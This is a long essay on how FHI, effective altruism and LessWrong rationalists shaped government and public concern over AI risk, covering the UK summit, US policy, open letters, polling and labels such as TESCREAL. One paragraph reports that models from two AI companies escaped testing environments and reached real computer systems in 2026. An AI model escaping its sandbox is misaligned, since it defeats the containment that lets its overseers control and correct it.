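FHI researchers had been advising British officials since at least 2014, and Toby Ord became the best known of them. In *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He considered AI that doesn't share human values the largest single risk, at one in ten. Ord was part of both FHI and the effective altruism movement, so the book can be credited to both.

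Sandberg counts a prime minister's quotation of Ord's book at the United Nations among FHI's policy successes. Johnson (2021), in *PM speech at the UN General Assembly*, compared humanity to a sixteen-year-old and borrowed Ord's remark that we are "just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble". He was warning about climate change and asking for commitments before a summit in Glasgow, and he mentioned AI once, as a way to produce more food.

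Two years earlier, in another speech to the General Assembly, Johnson had wondered whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators" sent back to cull the human race. So he already knew of the idea, and quoting Ord doesn't show that he accepted it.

*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021), a report to the government in June 2021, is better evidence of FHI's influence. It had eleven authors, mostly from FHI, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and a London think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. It covers AI and biological threats because climate change and nuclear weapons already got much more attention from policymakers. This is the neglectedness test that effective altruists use to choose causes.

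Ord and colleagues wrote that human-level AI would pose an extreme risk if its objectives didn't match people's. Their proposals were modest:

- £600,000 a year to track progress in AI research
- £1.5 million a year to bring technical experts into government
- £200,000 a year to test the security of AI systems throughout their working lives
- a commitment to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons
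- a new official definition of lethal autonomous weapons

*Future Proof* also called for £35 million a year of free computing power for research on AI safety and other socially useful projects, and a minister praised it in a speech. Ord separately sent Parliament *Three lines of defence*, a plan for managing extreme risks.

*Future Proof* urged the UK government to cover extreme risks in its forthcoming AI strategy. Three months later, the *National AI Strategy* said that ministers took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. The timing and vocabulary suggest that FHI and its allies had some influence, especially since several of the institute's junior researchers had worked in government on secondment. But the strategy's chapter on governing AI was mostly about existing regulators, data protection and technical standards. The government had accepted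 the argument in writing more than a year before ChatGPT, but had done very little about it.

### The taskforce and the summit

On 29 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper that set out a "pro-innovation" approach to AI regulation and proposed no new AI law for the time being. On 7 June, Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety.

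In the ten weeks between, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Sunak also met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind briefed him that year on whether AI was an existential threat, according to New Statesman (2026). A writer on the law blog Inforrm thought claims of an existential threat had "jolted" Sunak, who had seemed firmly pro-technology, into action.

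The two men most visibly in charge came from technology investing. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's new £100 million AI taskforce, had called in an April *Financial Times* essay for a slower race to "God-like AI". Matt Clifford, who helped lead preparations for the summit, had co-founded the start-up investor Entrepreneur First. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a critical dossier on people around the summit, reports that DeepMind co-founders Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Clifford's company. Those investments connect Clifford to DeepMind rather than to Oxford or LessWrong.

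The three groups had stronger ties to the people who advised Hogarth and Clifford or did the technical work. Paul Christiano, who had long been active on LessWrong and had advised Open Philanthropy, joined the taskforce's advisory board alongside Yoshua Bengio. The Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy funded, was one of the taskforce's first research partners. Jade Leung, who co-wrote *Future Proof* and had worked on AI governance at FHI, became chief technology officer of the AI Safety Institute that grew out of the taskforce. Sunak could have held a summit without the three groups, but he would have had far fewer specialists to call on.

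### Washington

In the United States, AI risk began to reach government through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Jason Matheny, who had worked at FHI and later run the research agency of the US intelligence services, founded the center in January 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Its researchers wrote mostly about computer chips, skilled workers and competition with China, which policymakers in Washington already cared about, and seldom about extinction.

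Matheny joined the Biden White House in 2021 and became head of the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organization, the following year. In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Researchers at Matheny's centre had argued for controls on chipmaking technology, but the government cited China's military ambitions as the reason for the restrictions. The centre may have led officials to take a step that also matters for AI risk without convincing them of the risk.

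Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder, was also paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some of the fellows were already involved in negotiations over AI legislation. The reporting showed that they had access to policymakers, but it is much harder to tell whether they changed anyone's mind.

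Matheny's centre had been open for four years when Sam Altman testified at a Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Altman of his 2015 blog post about the threat from superhuman machines, then suggested he might have been thinking of the effect on jobs. In July, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, who all discussed outcomes far more dangerous than job losses.

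The rationalists had one clear opportunity of their own to reach lawmakers, in December 2023, when MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a private Senate forum on risk and "doomsday scenarios". President Biden's concern had a different source. His deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that Biden had found more to worry about after watching a new *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI. In October 2023, Biden ordered companies training the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

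| Step | Date | Main connection |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | January 2019 | FHI (founder), EA (money) |
| *The Precipice* | March 2020 | FHI and EA |
| *Future Proof* | June 2021 | FHI, with Cambridge |
| AI risk in Britain's AI strategy | September 2021 | Probably FHI |
| Hassabis's briefing of Sunak | 2023 | None directly |
| Leaders of the British taskforce and summit | 2023 | None |
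| Taskforce advisers and technical staff | 2023 | FHI, EA and LessWrong |
| Fellowships in Washington | 2023 | EA |
| MIRI at the Senate forum | December 2023 | LessWrong |

FHI and effective altruism have a much stronger claim than LessWrong to having made governments aware of AI risk in both countries. But the table leaves out indirect influence. Some of the people FHI and effective altruists sent to governments had first learned about AI risk from Yudkowsky.

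### Two open letters

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published the first of that year's two famous appeals, asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk, Bengio, Russell and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, and it eventually collected more than 30,000 signatures. Reuters found that the institute's registered European funders included Musk's foundation and Founders Pledge, an effective altruist group. The institute's largest known gift was the cryptocurrency it had received in 2021. As with the Puerto Rico conference, the organizers were close to all three groups but separate from them.

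No leading company paused, but the letter made AI risk front-page news. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the proposed pause did not go far enough. In TIME, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres that broke the rules. The next day, a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about Yudkowsky's warning that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the briefing room laughed.

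The second appeal was probably harder to ridicule. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published a single sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it. The statement didn't call for a halt to any work, so people who disagreed about policy could support it.

Effective altruism can fairly claim some of the credit for this statement. Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety more than $5 million the previous November. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has credited 80,000 Hours with steering him towards AI safety, though he doesn't call himself an effective altruist. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher and former student of Bengio's, suggested a one-sentence statement.

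Sunak responded within days, acknowledging that the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war would worry people and saying the government was looking at the issue very carefully. On 12 June António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told reporters that the alarm bells over AI were "loudest from the developers who designed it". He was clearly referring to the statement, since he repeated its comparison with nuclear war.

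### What the public thought

Many Americans said they were worried about AI long before they could use a chatbot. In 2015, soon after widely reported warnings from Musk and Stephen Hawking, Monmouth University polled Americans about AI as a threat to human existence. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran a more detailed survey for FHI in 2018. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked whether people feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In spring 2023, YouGov and Reuters/Ipsos asked about the danger to humanity.

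| Date | Pollster | Result among American adults |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Monmouth | 44% worried that AI could threaten human existence |
| June 2018 | Zhang and Dafoe | 12% expected human-level AI to be extremely bad, possibly causing extinction |
| November 2021 | Pew | 37% more concerned than excited |
| December 2022 | Pew | 38% more concerned than excited |
| January 2023 | Monmouth | 55% worried that AI could threaten human existence |
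| April 2023 | YouGov | 46% concerned that AI could end the human race |
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos | 61% said AI threatens humanity's future |
| August 2023 | Pew | 52% more concerned than excited |

Poll results are only safe to compare when the question is the same. Monmouth's figure rose by 11 points in eight years, all before the pause letter. Pew's figure barely changed in the year to December 2022, when ChatGPT had been out for two weeks, and then rose by 14 points in eight months. GPT-4, the two appeals and Hinton's resignation all came in those eight months, so the poll can't separate their effects. Pew's question also covers privacy, jobs and other everyday concerns.

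News coverage had started changing earlier. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied 30 years of articles in *The New York Times*, up to 2016, and found that discussion of AI had grown sharply since 2009. It was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, but worries about losing control of AI had increased toward the end of that period. Until 2023, the danger was mainly a subject for features and book reviews. That year, reporters asked about it at White House briefings, and the extinction statement made headlines around the world.

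David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed effective altruists for Americans' pessimism about the technology, claiming that "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy had reshaped the debate (Fortune, 2025). He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States saw more benefits than harms in AI. However, an Ipsos poll had found a similar gap in late 2021, with 78% in China and 35% in the United States. Americans were therefore already unenthusiastic a year before ChatGPT, and had become slightly more positive by the time Sacks complained.

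### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the people most likely to have brought AI risk to governments and the public independently of all three groups. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, so nobody could credibly claim that they didn't understand the technology.

Hinton explained his change of mind almost entirely in technical terms. He had assumed that making neural networks more like the brain would make them better. By early 2023 he suspected they already had a better way of learning than the brain. GPT-4 held far more knowledge than any person, although it had far fewer connections than a human brain. Thousands of copies of a model could also learn different things and immediately share what they learned, which people cannot do. He no longer thought machines cleverer than people were 30 to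 50 years away.

Hinton had continued his research after talking with Bostrom years earlier. His case fits the view that progress in AI would eventually have alarmed people even without any advocates.

Bengio's case is more mixed. He has written that he had known the arguments for years, partly from his own students and from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), but had kept them at a distance. He had also attended the Future of Life Institute's 2017 conference in California. When he used ChatGPT over the winter of 2022–23, he realized he had badly misjudged how soon machines would master language, and he also began thinking about his young grandson's future. The technology made him act, but Russell, Krueger and others had already explained to him what could go wrong.

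Hinton and Bengio then used platforms that advocates had built. Bengio signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, and both signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. They would surely have found an audience without this help, since Hinton's resignation was news around the world. But the statement turned the worries of individual scientists into something a prime minister could treat as expert opinion, and producing it took an organization with staff and money.

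### Technology or advocates?

The timing of government action suggests that officials were largely responding to ChatGPT, which weakens the case for crediting any of the three groups. Advocates had access to the British government from 2014 and a well-funded centre in Washington from 2019, yet before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 they had achieved little on AI risk beyond a few sentences in official documents. Within a year of the release, Britain had set up a £100 million taskforce and held a summit, and the United States had issued an executive order.

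ChatGPT explains why officials acted in 2023, but it explains less well what they did. GPT-4 was already out when Sunak's government published its white paper in March. No more powerful model had been released to the public by June, but by then Sunak had heard from Hassabis and other company leaders and had seen the extinction statement. His summit was mainly about dangers from the most advanced models, including loss of control, whereas a government concerned only about chatbots could have held one on jobs or false information.

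Later events also suggest that officials did not simply become more worried as AI improved. By February 2025 AI was much more capable, but different politicians were in charge and were listening to different people. The French hosts of the next major summit, held in Paris that month, emphasized investment, and the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the audience that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same month.

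Governments therefore probably wouldn't have acted on a large scale without progress in AI, but advocates influenced how they acted, particularly in Britain. They could do so quickly because they had spent years preparing proposals and training people.

### Yudkowsky's book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public. They argued that developers grow modern AI systems through training rather than designing them line by line, so nobody can be sure what goals a system will end up with. They called for an international ban on building superintelligent machines.

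The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, and its admirers included the actor Stephen Fry and former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. It reached people who would never have read LessWrong, and it is the clearest case since 2023 of the rationalists taking their message to a mass audience themselves rather than through people they had influenced.

Not all effective altruists welcomed the book. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, accepted that the danger was serious but found the book's argument for near-certain doom weak. Sales are a poor measure of how many people it persuaded, because many buyers of a book with that title were probably already worried.

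### The resignation that reached 100 million views

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, and gave his warning, in a post on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the response with those to earlier resignations:

| Who resigned | From | Date | Views of the post |
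|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million, in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million, within days |

Politicians reacted just as quickly. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate had backed the same legislation.

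Coxon's argument wasn't new, but it drew a strong reaction partly because his colleagues agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and Fortune (2026) reported that he put the chance of that at more than 10% within a decade. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, write that calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies also added to the surge of attention.

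News that summer had made the warning easier to believe. In July OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had escaped from testing environments and got into real computer systems, as PBS noted in its report on Coxon. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies then signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of pacing AI development.

Lichtenberg's explanation is that data centres are unpopular. By September, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll disapproved of building them rapidly, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Opinion had turned in February and March 2026, just as Sharma's warning came and went. This could well have made Coxon's audience more receptive, but people who worry about electricity prices don't necessarily believe that AI could end humanity.

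He also suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it. Cascades can spread true warnings as well as false ones, and they can start from small accidents, such as which accounts share a post first. If so, the difference between 1 million views and 100 million is weak evidence of the quality of the argument or of who deserves credit for it.

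Critics argued that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would suit them, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) summarized. That explanation doesn't fit Coxon very well, because he left two months before he would have gained full rights to his shares and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation.

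### Who carries the message now

By late 2026 the best-known warnings came from people inside the AI companies. Coxon's authority came from his work rather than membership of any movement, but the three groups had helped shape the careers of some of the people who backed him. Hubinger, for example, had been drawn into alignment research partly by a forum guide and had worked at MIRI. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement with effective altruist funding, was explaining each new incident in its newsletter.

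After FHI closed, it could have influence only through its former staff and its books. Its influence at the United Nations had begun several years earlier. Ord advised the Secretary-General's office and, according to *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, contributed as an outside expert to Guterres's 2021 report on the UN's future. He urged international institutions to start dealing with risks even worse than Covid-19.

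When Guterres explains his concern about AI, he cites its developers rather than philosophers. On 16 September 2026, eight days after Coxon's post, he listed "runaway artificial intelligence" among three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and inequality. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he said the world couldn't ignore the concerns of people on the front lines of AI development. He had also pointed to the developers in 2023, so his concern can't have originated with Coxon. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that the UN's own scientific panel had also warned in June 2026 that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

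On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks. He wanted independent oversight, credible ways to test powerful systems, and openness about serious incidents and near misses. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also urged support for an international effort to keep the most advanced models under human control.

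Participants wanted more AI as well as safer AI. They proposed shared regional pools of specialized chips so that poorer countries could build their own systems, a concern that had little to do with Oxford or LessWrong. The United States, where most of the leading companies are based, had meanwhile chosen to rely mainly on self-regulation. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), President Trump had brought together leading executives in September to sign an agreement based on that approach.

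## Why commentators treat the three groups as one

Writers who broadly agree about where the worry over AI came from often name its source differently. Kleske points to the rationalists. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, blames effective altruism for a race to build harmful AI and describes the movement as "based largely out of Oxford University and Silicon Valley". FHI was also based at Oxford, and the rationalists are based roughly in Silicon Valley.

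### Shared people, offices and donors

The three groups are easy to confuse because they had close ties. FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism shared offices in Oxford, and Toby Ord worked at FHI while helping to build effective altruism. Nick Beckstead and Daniel Dewey went from FHI to Open Philanthropy, and Luke Muehlhauser went there from MIRI. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had known each other since the 1990s and wrote a book chapter together.

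The same donors also appear repeatedly. Jaan Tallinn, who gave to MIRI for years, invested early in DeepMind and co-founded both Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, as the philosopher Émile Torres notes in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. In 2017 Open Philanthropy made grants to both FHI and MIRI, so anyone tracing the funding from then on would have found a single network.

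The three groups overlapped much less in 2010, when FHI and MIRI had mostly different funders and effective altruism did not yet have a name. They grew closer over time, so a description that fits 2018 can be badly wrong about the years when people first made the arguments about AI risk.

The readerships overlap too, since many effective altruists first heard of the movement on LessWrong or Scott Alexander's blog. But the EA Survey's figures on this don't show how many effective altruists consider themselves rationalists, since someone could learn about malaria charities on LessWrong and never go back. They also don't show what share of LessWrong's readers are effective altruists.

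### What the overlap hides

An effective altruist can spend a career improving the lives of chickens and have no opinion about AI. Some who worry about catastrophes also support other causes. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* describes people who work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets. Rationalists don't need to support any particular cause, since their community formed around reasoning well. To join FHI, people had to be hired by Oxford, and signing a pledge or reading a blog was not enough.

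Members also notice differences in temperament. One effective altruist suggested online that rationalists care less about animals, trust blunt honesty more and are more open to strange or controversial ideas, but said this was only an impression and asked for corrections. Another distinguished the habit of using reason and evidence, which both communities value, from rationalist culture, with its jargon and norms such as polyamory. Effective altruists who want to keep their distance from rationalists may share the habit but object to the culture.

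The groups also disagree about AI itself. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen calls the agreement between the worldviews of Yudkowsky and Open Philanthropy "ostensible". Both accept that AI could kill everyone, but they disagree about how suddenly it will advance and what to do about it. Using a single label for both obscures this disagreement, which is the main one within AI safety.

### Alexander's list

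In November 2023, soon after Sam Altman returned to OpenAI, critics were saying that effective altruism had achieved nothing except the boardroom fight and Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud. *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, Scott Alexander's reply on Astral Codex Ten, lists accomplishments that include saving about 200,000 lives, mostly from malaria. On AI, Alexander credited the movement with founding the field of AI safety and building it up until Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of others endorsed it.

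Alexander counted an accomplishment if effective altruists had paid for it or done the work. He also warned readers that he was "slightly conflating EA, rationalism, and AI doomerism" to avoid the hard work of separating them.

The warning is honest, but the claim about founding the field depends on treating the groups as one. Alexander says effective altruism is about ten years old, which would mean it began around 2013. By then, MIRI had been working on the danger for about eight years, and FHI had held its first AI conference. Later in the essay, he remembers effective altruism as "three philosophers" and a few "weird Bay Area nerds with a blog". If the nerds with the blog were effective altruists from the start, the movement did help to found the field, but only because that definition includes the rationalists' early work.

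His test is also very easy to pass, because it doesn't account for who else contributed or whether the work would have happened anyway. The Oxford Martin School could use it to claim credit for FHI's early research on AI, much of which the school paid for, and Musk could claim credit for the research that followed the Puerto Rico conference.

Alexander's sources credited campaigns with getting 800 million chickens out of cages. He halved that number because some of the organizations involved had no ties to effective altruism. He made no similar reduction for AI safety, though the case for one was at least as strong.

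His footnotes show how hard it is to sort people into movements. He credits effective altruism with developing RLHF, the training method behind ChatGPT, because at least two of the original paper's six authors called themselves effective altruists. He couldn't tell whether Anthropic's chief executive was an effective altruist. Larry Summers, who had just joined OpenAI's board, had said he believed in effective altruism, but he didn't seem worried about AI. Adam D'Angelo, another board member, had never identified with effective altruism or the AI risk movement, yet seemed to have taken the effective altruists' side against Altman.

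Alexander argues for a broad movement because he thinks the few people who care about distant deaths from tropical diseases are largely the same people who care about pandemics and superintelligence. They choose causes by reasoning about what matters. He compares them to a political party whose members tend to favour both gun control and abortion rights. This is a good reason to put malaria donors and AI safety donors in one movement, but not to credit effective altruists with MIRI's work in 2005, before they had organized.

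Other effective altruists have repeated the claim without his caveat. One, writing about research into the welfare of AI systems, said that AI safety emerged from the effective altruism community, whose members "made the first significant efforts to build this field".

### Ord among the rationalists

The journalist Matthew Yglesias shifted credit the other way, toward the rationalists. In his newsletter, Slow Boring, he criticized at length a February 2021 *New York Times* profile of Alexander's earlier blog, *Slate Star Codex*. He thought the newspaper had missed how far rationalist ideas reached beyond a few technology executives. As evidence, he placed Ord's *The Precipice* in "the rationalist firmament" and called Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, "rationalist-inspired". He also wrote that Open Philanthropy's way of giving "clearly reflects rationalist thinking", and quoted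 its three tests for a cause.

These examples fit effective altruism better. Ord helped found that movement, and its members routinely use the three tests. Yglesias even imagines "a rationalist" making the effective altruists' usual complaint about philanthropy, objecting that MacKenzie Scott's gifts of more than $4 billion to 384 American charities would win praise without doing the most good.

Yglesias knew that effective altruism was distinct from rationalism. He spent several paragraphs on GiveWell's recommended charities and the Giving What We Can pledge, and argued that nobody could understand rationalist politics without them. He also said that by rationalism he meant a set of ideas, and that he knew little about the Bay Area community. In that loose sense, a book that estimates the probability of the world ending is rationalist.

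The essay barely touches on AI risk and wasn't trying to assign credit for it. But it never mentions FHI, where Ord worked as a philosopher, and a reader who took the label literally would credit his book to LessWrong.

### The TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres think commentators are right to group these communities and should include several more. They coined "TESCREAL" from the initials of seven overlapping ideologies, which Brennan defines roughly as follows:

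| Initials | Ideology | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves |
| E | Extropianism | Humanity should settle space and become, or create, very different kinds of mind |
| S | Singularitarianism | People will create superhuman intelligence fairly soon |
| C | Cosmism | Almost the same as extropianism |
| R | Rationalism | People can learn to form truer beliefs and make better decisions |
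| EA | Effective altruism | People should use reason and evidence to improve the world as much as possible |
| L | Longtermism | Effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

In Truthdig, Torres compares the seven ideologies to towns that have spread until nobody can see the borders between them. Each ideology grew out of earlier ones, often through the same people, and their communities have always overlapped.

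Torres also finds a common thread of eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Bostrom once listed as an existential risk the possibility that humanity would become less intelligent because less intellectually talented people had more children. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, traces the drive to build AGI to the same tradition and accuses the people pursuing AGI of using the language of safety to avoid accountability.

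The personal links are real, and the mailing lists of the 1990s are the best evidence for them. But Torres's definition of a "TESCREAList" is so broad that it almost guarantees overlap. It includes anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies, and Torres describes three of them, extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism, as variations of transhumanism. A transhumanist who expects superhuman AI therefore qualifies even if they have never met an effective altruist.

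Bundling the groups together also leads Torres into mistakes about their origins. Torres suggests seeing effective altruism as what happens when rationalists turn to ethics, but GiveWell is two years older than LessWrong, and Giving What We Can began in Oxford. Torres says that longtermism emerged from effective altruism in the early 2010s, but also that longtermists pioneered AI safety and helped bring about DeepMind, which began in 2010. Alexander made much the same error about dates to praise effective altruists. The dates work if Bostrom counts as a longtermist before the word existed, but then the credit or blame belongs to him and not to the later movement.

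Brennan, who writes sympathetically about rationalists and effective altruists, thinks the label has one good use: it can give outsiders a name for assumptions that insiders no longer notice. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will largely determine the future and that our descendants can spread through space. Brennan compares this to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would be struck by how much Republicans and Democrats have in common.

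Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists accept the argument about AI without wanting to become posthuman. The academic paper may be more careful than Torres's journalism. Globaia, which published a simplified guide to the paper, notes that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all the views, and that the paper's claim is about what drives the race to build AGI.

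The label could help explain that race, but it is much less useful for explaining who made people aware of AI risk, because it covers both Yudkowsky and Andreessen, who has argued that the chance of disaster is very low.

### A single community of AI safety

A more modest argument for grouping comes from Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher who studied the field at Princeton. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that several overlapping communities have merged into one "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine four places where its members meet or work:

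- web forums and career advice
- forecasts of AI progress
- AI safety research
- prize competitions

They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about AI. Wanting to do the most good, the student takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers on the forums in the evenings. The student has a book from FHI, a motive from effective altruism and probably a LessWrong account, and has no reason to keep track of which group each came from.

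This fits the mixture of influences that respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey reported. The first LessWrong readers to comment on the paper's abstract complained that the paragraphs were too long but didn't dispute the argument.

The word "merged" implies that the communities were once separate, so the paper's argument is compatible with giving FHI, MIRI and effective altruism separate credit for the early years. Its account of origins is less clear about this. Ahmed and colleagues date the community to the early 2000s and call effective altruism's ideas foundational to AI safety, although the movement took shape about a decade later. They name effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety as the core ideas that brought people together, but not rationalism, which Kleske treats as the main source.

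Grouping the three communities is right for estimating how much less the world would worry about AI if none of them had existed, but estimating what effective altruism added requires separating them. In the invented example of 100 officials, calling the writers, academics and funders all "effective altruists" would raise the movement's credit from the funders' 26.7 to the full 100.

Commentators have since extended the idea of a single culture to an earlier period. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* moves almost directly from Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines to the culture that Ahmed and colleagues describe. Wiener had a similar worry, but he died in 1964 and belonged to none of these communities. Ahmed was still developing the argument in May 2025, when UC Santa Cruz (2025) advertised her talk on how AGI went from "a niche thought experiment" to something policymakers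 treat as inevitable.

### Who benefits from a single label

A broad label lets insiders claim more successes. Alexander even counted Politico's accusation that effective altruists had taken over Washington as an achievement. He accepted the FTX disaster as one of the movement's mistakes, but described it as "allying with a crypto billionaire who turned out to be a scammer", which makes Bankman-Fried sound like an outsider. Yet a footnote supporting the claim that effective altruists helped to found Anthropic lists Bankman-Fried among the investors.

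Insiders also have reasons to separate the groups when something goes wrong. Dustin Moskovitz distanced himself from the LessWrong community in 2024, and one effective altruist had the impression that this was because of racism associated with a conference called Manifest. Another commenter warned against counting only the rationalists' failures. The commenter thought the rationalists had seen the importance of AI and Covid-19 early, but admitted that it was sometimes hard to tell their successes from effective altruism's.

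Some insiders accept that the groups share blame. One wrote that the rationalists had given effective altruism goodwill and labour, run events with it and taken its funders' money, so they were "not clean" of its mistakes. This position is at least consistent, since a community that takes some credit for another's successes because it helped should also accept some blame for the failures.

Critics usually want to show that a small, connected group has too much power, which is harder to do with separate histories of an Oxford institute, a web forum and a charity movement. The TESCREAL paper and the one by Ahmed and colleagues appeared in the same special issue of a journal. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue was about how the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say. Who funds whom matters more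 to that subject than who had an idea first. Torres also says the acronym is useful simply because repeating seven long names is tedious.

Critics with opposite complaints can use the same label. Alexander observed that opponents of AI see effective altruists as publicists for the AI companies, while supporters of AI think effective altruists want to ban all AI research. Each side can find real examples in the wider network.

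Journalists need short labels. In a profile of the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, Fortune (2025) used a short and accurate one for LessWrong, "a hub for rationalist and AI-safety ideas". 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) reported on a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania. Its subheading describes the movement's college-aged members as determined to rescue humanity from AI. A reader who knew only that description would not guess that the movement also buys malaria nets.

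### Wei Dai and Yudkowsky

In 2026 an argument about Aschenbrenner's hedge fund turned into one about who belongs to which community. Aschenbrenner had worked for OpenAI and the FTX Future Fund before founding the hedge fund, Situational Awareness, which he named after his widely read essay on AI. The fund lost heavily in July and put $500 million into a chip-making start-up. On X, Yudkowsky accused effective altruism of a long tradition of doing "the worst possible thing about AI".

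Wei Dai, who had been discussing AI risk with Yudkowsky since their mailing-list days, objected to Yudkowsky's distinction between "my people" and effective altruists. Luke Muehlhauser had run MIRI, and Carl Shulman, who was connected with the fund, had worked there. Both had been prominent rationalists before they became effective altruists. Dai asked whether people automatically stopped being Yudkowsky's people when they joined the other movement. Without a better explanation, he wrote, the distinction looked like tribalism or a way of avoiding blame.

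Yudkowsky replied that it had never been hard early on to tell who belonged to which group. He recalled that when he first met Aschenbrenner, Aschenbrenner asked why he wasn't adjusting his forecasts towards those of all the smart people who expected advanced AI to take longer. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't consider those people his equals in judgment, and Aschenbrenner walked away. Yudkowsky thinks effective altruists defer too readily to people they respect. He added that he had been glad for Muehlhauser when Muehlhauser moved to Open Philanthropy, because MIRI had never suited Muehlhauser.

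That is a real difference in how people form beliefs, and another participant who knew Shulman and Muehlhauser said both had seemed different from Yudkowsky for more than a decade. But Yudkowsky was relying on his memory of people whose later careers he already knew. Dai pointed out that in 2013 he had tried to persuade Shulman, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky to judge MIRI's plans by how similar cases usually turn out, and failed with all three. He also thought working for a fund that borrowed so heavily was an odd choice for anyone known for modesty about their own judgment.

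Yudkowsky also used a broad label when he wrote that effective altruists had "picked" Aschenbrenner to run "their hedge fund". A commenter replied that Aschenbrenner had probably wanted to start the fund himself, and that effective altruists had probably supplied only a minority of its money.

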